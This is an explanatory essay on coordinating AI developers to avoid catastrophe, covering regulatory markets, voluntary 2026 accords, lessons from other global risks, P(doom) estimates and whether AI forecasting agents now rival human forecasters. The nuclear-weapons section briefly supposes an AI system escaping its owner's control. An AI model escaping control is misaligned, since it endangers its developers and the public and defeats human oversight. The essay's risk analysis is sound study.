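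Markets work well for safety that customers can buy. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, so a developer can profit from building one. But no customer has much reason to pay for a slightly lower risk of a global catastrophe, since everyone else would get the benefit for free. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes to address this by having private regulators compete under government oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on the idea. Private bodies would write standards, test models and audit companies, and a government body would review their licences periodically without prescribing their methods. This could produce better tests than a ministry would write, but it could also encourage leniency if AI companies can choose their own regulator. The system would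 then depend on whether the government can identify bad regulators when it reviews their licences.

In community self-organizing, the people involved make and enforce the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that have managed shared fisheries and pastures this way. It can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the same parties keep meeting. Suppose the original race repeats, each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both sides rush forever after any betrayal. A developer who stays careful can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total, and one who betrays the other can expect 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

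Companies that expect to compete for decades could meet that condition. Two developers could not if both think the first to reach superintelligence wins everything, because there would be no later round in which to punish a betrayal. Self-organizing therefore looks much more promising for near-term corporate competition than for the long-term races that worry people most. Hadfield and Clark object to self-regulation because it lacks political accountability and companies often adopt it to ward off government regulation. Employees can also organize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the frontier", from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

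De Neufville and Baum wrote before the two voluntary agreements of autumn 2026, so this application of their framework is not theirs. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. This is self-organizing with a government as host. The assurance from good audits could be enough if mutual care is worth 5, but not if it is worth 3, because a voluntary accord doesn't penalize rushing. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms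 sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts are useful even with members missing, since each alert adds to the total. The missing signatures matter a lot for preventing a catastrophe that any one leading developer could cause, because that is a weakest-link problem.

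### Four other global risks

Payoff tables leave out how people come to believe in a danger and decide to act on it. Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, looked for answers in the history of biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The other authors were Anthony Barrett and Gary Ackerman, and the chapter appeared in *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Maurizio Tinnirello. They draw four lessons from the cases taken together:

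- Even an extremely severe risk may not move people to act.
- Incentives and cultural or intellectual leanings affect how people see a risk, perhaps most when its size is uncertain.
- Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed only with support from people who stand to lose from them.
- Wider social and political conditions heavily shape both the risk and the response.

**Biotechnology.** In 1974 leading biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that researchers kept to the moratorium although they disagreed about it. The next year scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California and decided to allow most of the research under strict guidelines but forbid the most dangerous experiments. The US National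 Institutes of Health then made the guidelines a condition of funding.

This is a good example of people supporting limits they stood to lose from, since biologists helped write the limits on their own work. But they gave up most of that work only briefly, and a single agency funded much of their research. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so no public funder has the same influence over it. The chapter also covers gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly and remains disputed. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, resumed it in 2017 and ordered a new pause in 2025.

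People also disagree about the lessons of Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute used the name for its 2017 AI principles. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, class these as industry-driven and use the history of biotechnology to show the limits of such principles.

**Nuclear weapons.** Baum and colleagues think the first race to build a nuclear bomb shows what an AI race could be like, because both technologies may be of great strategic importance to major military powers. The United States began in earnest because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the American project continued, so a race can evidently go on after its original justification is gone. Politics also affected later arms control, and the United States and the Soviet Union made major cuts to their arsenals only after relations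 improved in the late 1980s.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on control. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while anyone who steals an AI model can copy it. The Manhattan Project was also a secret government program with one customer, whereas private companies sell AI to the public. A bomb mainly threatens the people it is aimed at, but an AI system that escapes control also endangers its owner, which should give a developer who believes this could happen more reason for restraint.

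**Global warming.** Large companies profit from fossil fuels, and the industry tried to play down the dangers of burning them, helped by the uncertainty in early climate forecasts. This is the clearest case of incentives affecting perception, and the authors think AI companies could take the same path.

AI companies have not followed that path closely so far. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and their companies kept building more capable models. The prisoner's dilemma would explain this and denial would not, since a developer can see the danger and still expect to lose by slowing down alone. The danger from AI is also harder to measure, because no instrument tracks how close AI is to a catastrophe the way public temperature records track warming.

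Policymakers learned to take the danger of a large asteroid impact seriously, although it once had what GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* calls a high "giggle factor". In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, a goal it later met. In 2022 NASA deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

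Asteroid defense is the most encouraging case and probably the least like AI. No industry makes money from asteroids, no country gains by letting one hit Earth, and astronomers can count the large ones and calculate their paths. A single space agency can do most of the work, so it is close to a best-single-effort problem. The case shows that governments can get past ridicule, but it is little evidence of whether they would act against the interests of some of the world's most valuable companies.

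Four hand-picked cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't show how often each lesson holds. Lessons phrased with "may" and "often" are also hard to refute. Other authors draw different lessons from similar history. Beard and Bronson (2023), for example, recommend managing the pace of scientific research and placing its findings in the public domain. The second recommendation is harder to apply to gain-of-function research, where much of the dispute was about whether publishing the results was safe.

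A case outside the original four is a fairer test of the lessons. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls for years, but it began to support international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling substitutes. That fits the lesson about people who stand to lose, and it suggests that reducing their losses can win their support.

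## De Neufville on AI progress, AI danger and AI forecasters

De Neufville wrote his GCRI papers on AI with colleagues, but he writes his newsletter alone. In June 2023 he published *What Kind of Future Will AI Bring?*, subtitled "Believe some of the hype". *Forecasting the End of the World*, subtitled "New estimates of p(doom)", followed in July, and *Could AI Eat the World?* in November. He published *The Coming Economic Singularity* in May 2025, *Through AI, Darkly* in August 2025, and *Something Big*, subtitled "AI comes at you fast", in March 2026.

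In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, his essay of 22 August 2026, de Neufville explains that he used to think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, weren't particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped that view once they began solving important open problems in mathematics, and he expects more computing power to keep improving them. He has no widely known date by which he expects AI to match people at most work, and no widely known P(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The essay gives neither.

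### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known estimates of AI risk by superforecasters come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

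The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Someone's P(doom) can therefore be several times higher if "doom" includes catastrophes short of extinction. Months of discussion did little to close the gap between the groups.

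It is unclear whether de Neufville was one of the 80 superforecasters, and his 2026 essay does not discuss the gap.

The superforecasters had proven records, but over short periods. The organisers also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. This could mean that forecasts become more extreme when nobody will ever check them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose own estimate of AI risk was higher, says in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the superforecasters' numbers made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

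Since then, the superforecasters have done worse than the experts on the AI questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked how well AI would score by June 2025 on three tests of competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension. It reported that the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and that superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one.

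These misses are correlated, because if AI improves faster than a forecaster expected, most of that forecaster's AI predictions will be wrong together. Ten misses may therefore amount to one mistake. The misses also bear on only part of the extinction estimate. The chance of extinction is roughly the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause it, multiplied by the chance that it then does. If the superforecasters had put the chance of such AI by 2100 at 50% and now thought it certain, their 0.38% estimate would rise only to 0.76%. The rest of the gap has to come from a disagreement about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about that. Faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe, though, so it could also raise the chance that powerful AI causes extinction.

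### Whether P(doom) should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they call the numbers speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A probability can come from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. No AI has ever wiped out a species like ours, and there is no theory of AI comparable to the physics that lets astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, which nobody can test on an event like this. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

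An obvious reply is that policies should also help if the risk is high. If nobody knows the risk, governments have no more reason to act as though it is tiny than as though it is large. De Neufville says of forecasting in general that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. By this reasoning, a government that decides to do nothing about AI is also making a forecast.

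The disagreement matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 3 million lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 24 million on the experts'. A cheap measure is well worth it on either estimate. An expensive one, such as a long moratorium on AI research, might be worth it at the experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and we can't use scores to determine which estimate is better. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both may be far too high. If the true risk is a thousandth of the superforecasters' figure, the measure would save only about 3,000 lives in expectation, and even some cheap measures become hard to justify.

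### How an AI forecasting agent works

An AI forecasting agent is a language model equipped to research a question and give a probability without a human doing the analysis. A typical one searches the news, breaks the question into smaller ones, makes several separate forecasts and combines them.

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots to compare the underlying models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, each bot has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also instructs the bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which is similar to de Neufville's habit of starting from a base rate.

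Many agents finish with a correction that resembles Good Judgment's "extremizing". If p is the agent's raw probability, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The developer chooses a and b to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a is greater than 1 and b is 0, the correction pushes forecasts away from 50%. With a = 1.5, for example, 70% becomes 78%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, reports that this kind of correction produced a small but statistically significant improvement.

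### De Neufville's change of mind

De Neufville was skeptical of AI forecasting systems for years. In October 2024 he published *Can AI Compete With Human Forecasters?*, subtitled "It looks like not yet". He followed it in July 2025 with *Language Models Still Can't Forecast*, where he wrote that the best models could not yet compete with the best people on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true at the time.

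The evidence from 2025 supports him. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b / h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots give an event a 70% chance, the professionals give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −13.

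| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Metaculus found no clear improvement by mid-2025, so there was little reason to expect the bots to catch up within a year.

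Toby Shevlane, who runs the AI forecasting company Mantic, did expect it. In an interview that de Neufville published in November 2025, Shevlane predicted that within a few months it would no longer be clear that systems like Mantic's were worse than human professionals. This turned out to be a good forecast.

By August 2026 de Neufville thought the agents were close to human performance, partly because of progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that language models can reason, but it doesn't show that they can forecast, because nobody can check a 70% forecast of an election the way a mathematician can check a proof.

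His other reason is more convincing. De Neufville used to think that human judgment was essential to forecasting, and that AI would struggle because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. An agent doesn't need this shortcut, since a language model, he says, can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases. For one question, an agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

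A survey of 39 bot makers in autumn 2025 offers some support for this. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of the winners. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. An agent is also fast enough to repeat its research every day, which should help keep forecasts up to date, something de Neufville does badly himself.

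He still sees flaws in the agents. They can't always open web pages that people can read, a problem he expects developers to fix fairly easily. They also sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters make. He expects these problems to be harder to solve, but points out that people have them too.

De Neufville has a commercial interest in this question. The agent in both of his examples belongs to Preseen, the AI forecasting company he has been working with, as he says in the essay. He mentions that Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. He doesn't mention its ranking in the summer contest. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported in early July that the same bot was down to about 40th there. But de Neufville is also paid to make forecasts for Good Judgment,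 which sells human forecasts and has the opposite interest. His change of mind needs to be checked against evidence from other people.

### How close the agents are

De Neufville cites ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Failing to find a difference is weaker than evidence of equality, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

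Good Judgment objected strongly in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it was comparing new AI systems with a two-year-old human result. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research from the original tournament showed that teams beat individuals. FRI had acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

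Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. Software generates half of the benchmark's questions from data such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for those FRI shows the AI systems in its main tournament the current market forecast. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which is almost perfect copying. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly improved on those prices, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. So FRI's market questions are poor evidence that AI has independent judgment, but they don't show that the superforecasters have more of it.

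Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market while superforecasters beat it. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.013, so this one case shows very little difference in accuracy. De Neufville's rule about leaving room for surprises would also count against a forecast of 100%.

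Metaculus's comparison avoids the worst of these problems. The professionals make new forecasts each season, have three days for each question, and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots can't see. Good Judgment cited these contests as proof that people still win "by a large margin", which was true until mid-2025 but not in 2026. In the latest contest, the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

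The bots did better in the Metaculus Cup. According to Alexander, Metaculus users in early July put the chance of a bot winning the summer contest at 15%. When de Neufville wrote his essay in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. He called such results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. By November, Alexander counted the Cup among the tests on which AI forecasters equal or beat the best people. But a Cup has only about fifty questions and can attract more than a thousand entrants, so winning probably takes luck as well as skill.

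Together, these results support de Neufville's claim that the agents are close to the best human forecasters. They don't establish that the agents are better, and nearly all the live evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few months.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In a passage Alexander quotes, they argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance and that people are already near the limit. In the Brier formula, the error from chance is the part of the expected score that depends only on the question. A tie between bots and people in 2026 fits their prediction, but it would also occur if the bots were about to overtake everyone. Alexander, who disagrees with them on most things, thinks two more years should settle the matter.

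### What decision makers need

De Neufville now thinks producing accurate forecasts may be easier than working out how to use them. He argues that a single probability is more useful to academics who study accuracy than to decision-makers. Decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and they usually have many options to compare. Asking a group of human forecasters about each option is often too slow and expensive.

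AI agents are certainly cheaper than human forecasters. Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether a new project would halve the rate of colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The agent put the probability at 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people would keep using a preventive spray for a mild illness. Preseen's agent estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) included the reasoning of three companies' agents alongside their probabilities, so readers could compare the arguments.

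But the tournaments score only the probabilities. An agent could be well calibrated and still give a poor account of what would change the outcome. That account depends on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

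Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. As in de Neufville's mask mandate example, a party may win because the economy is already bad, so a crash after its victory doesn't show that the victory caused it. FRI is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test whether agents can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with an election. Until such tests produce results, de Neufville's hope that AI could make forecasting "a tool everyone can use" for decisions goes beyond the evidence.

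Agents have no better record than people on long-range questions about AI itself. Alexander asked two of them for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centers. FutureSearch's agent estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what the agents are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust them.
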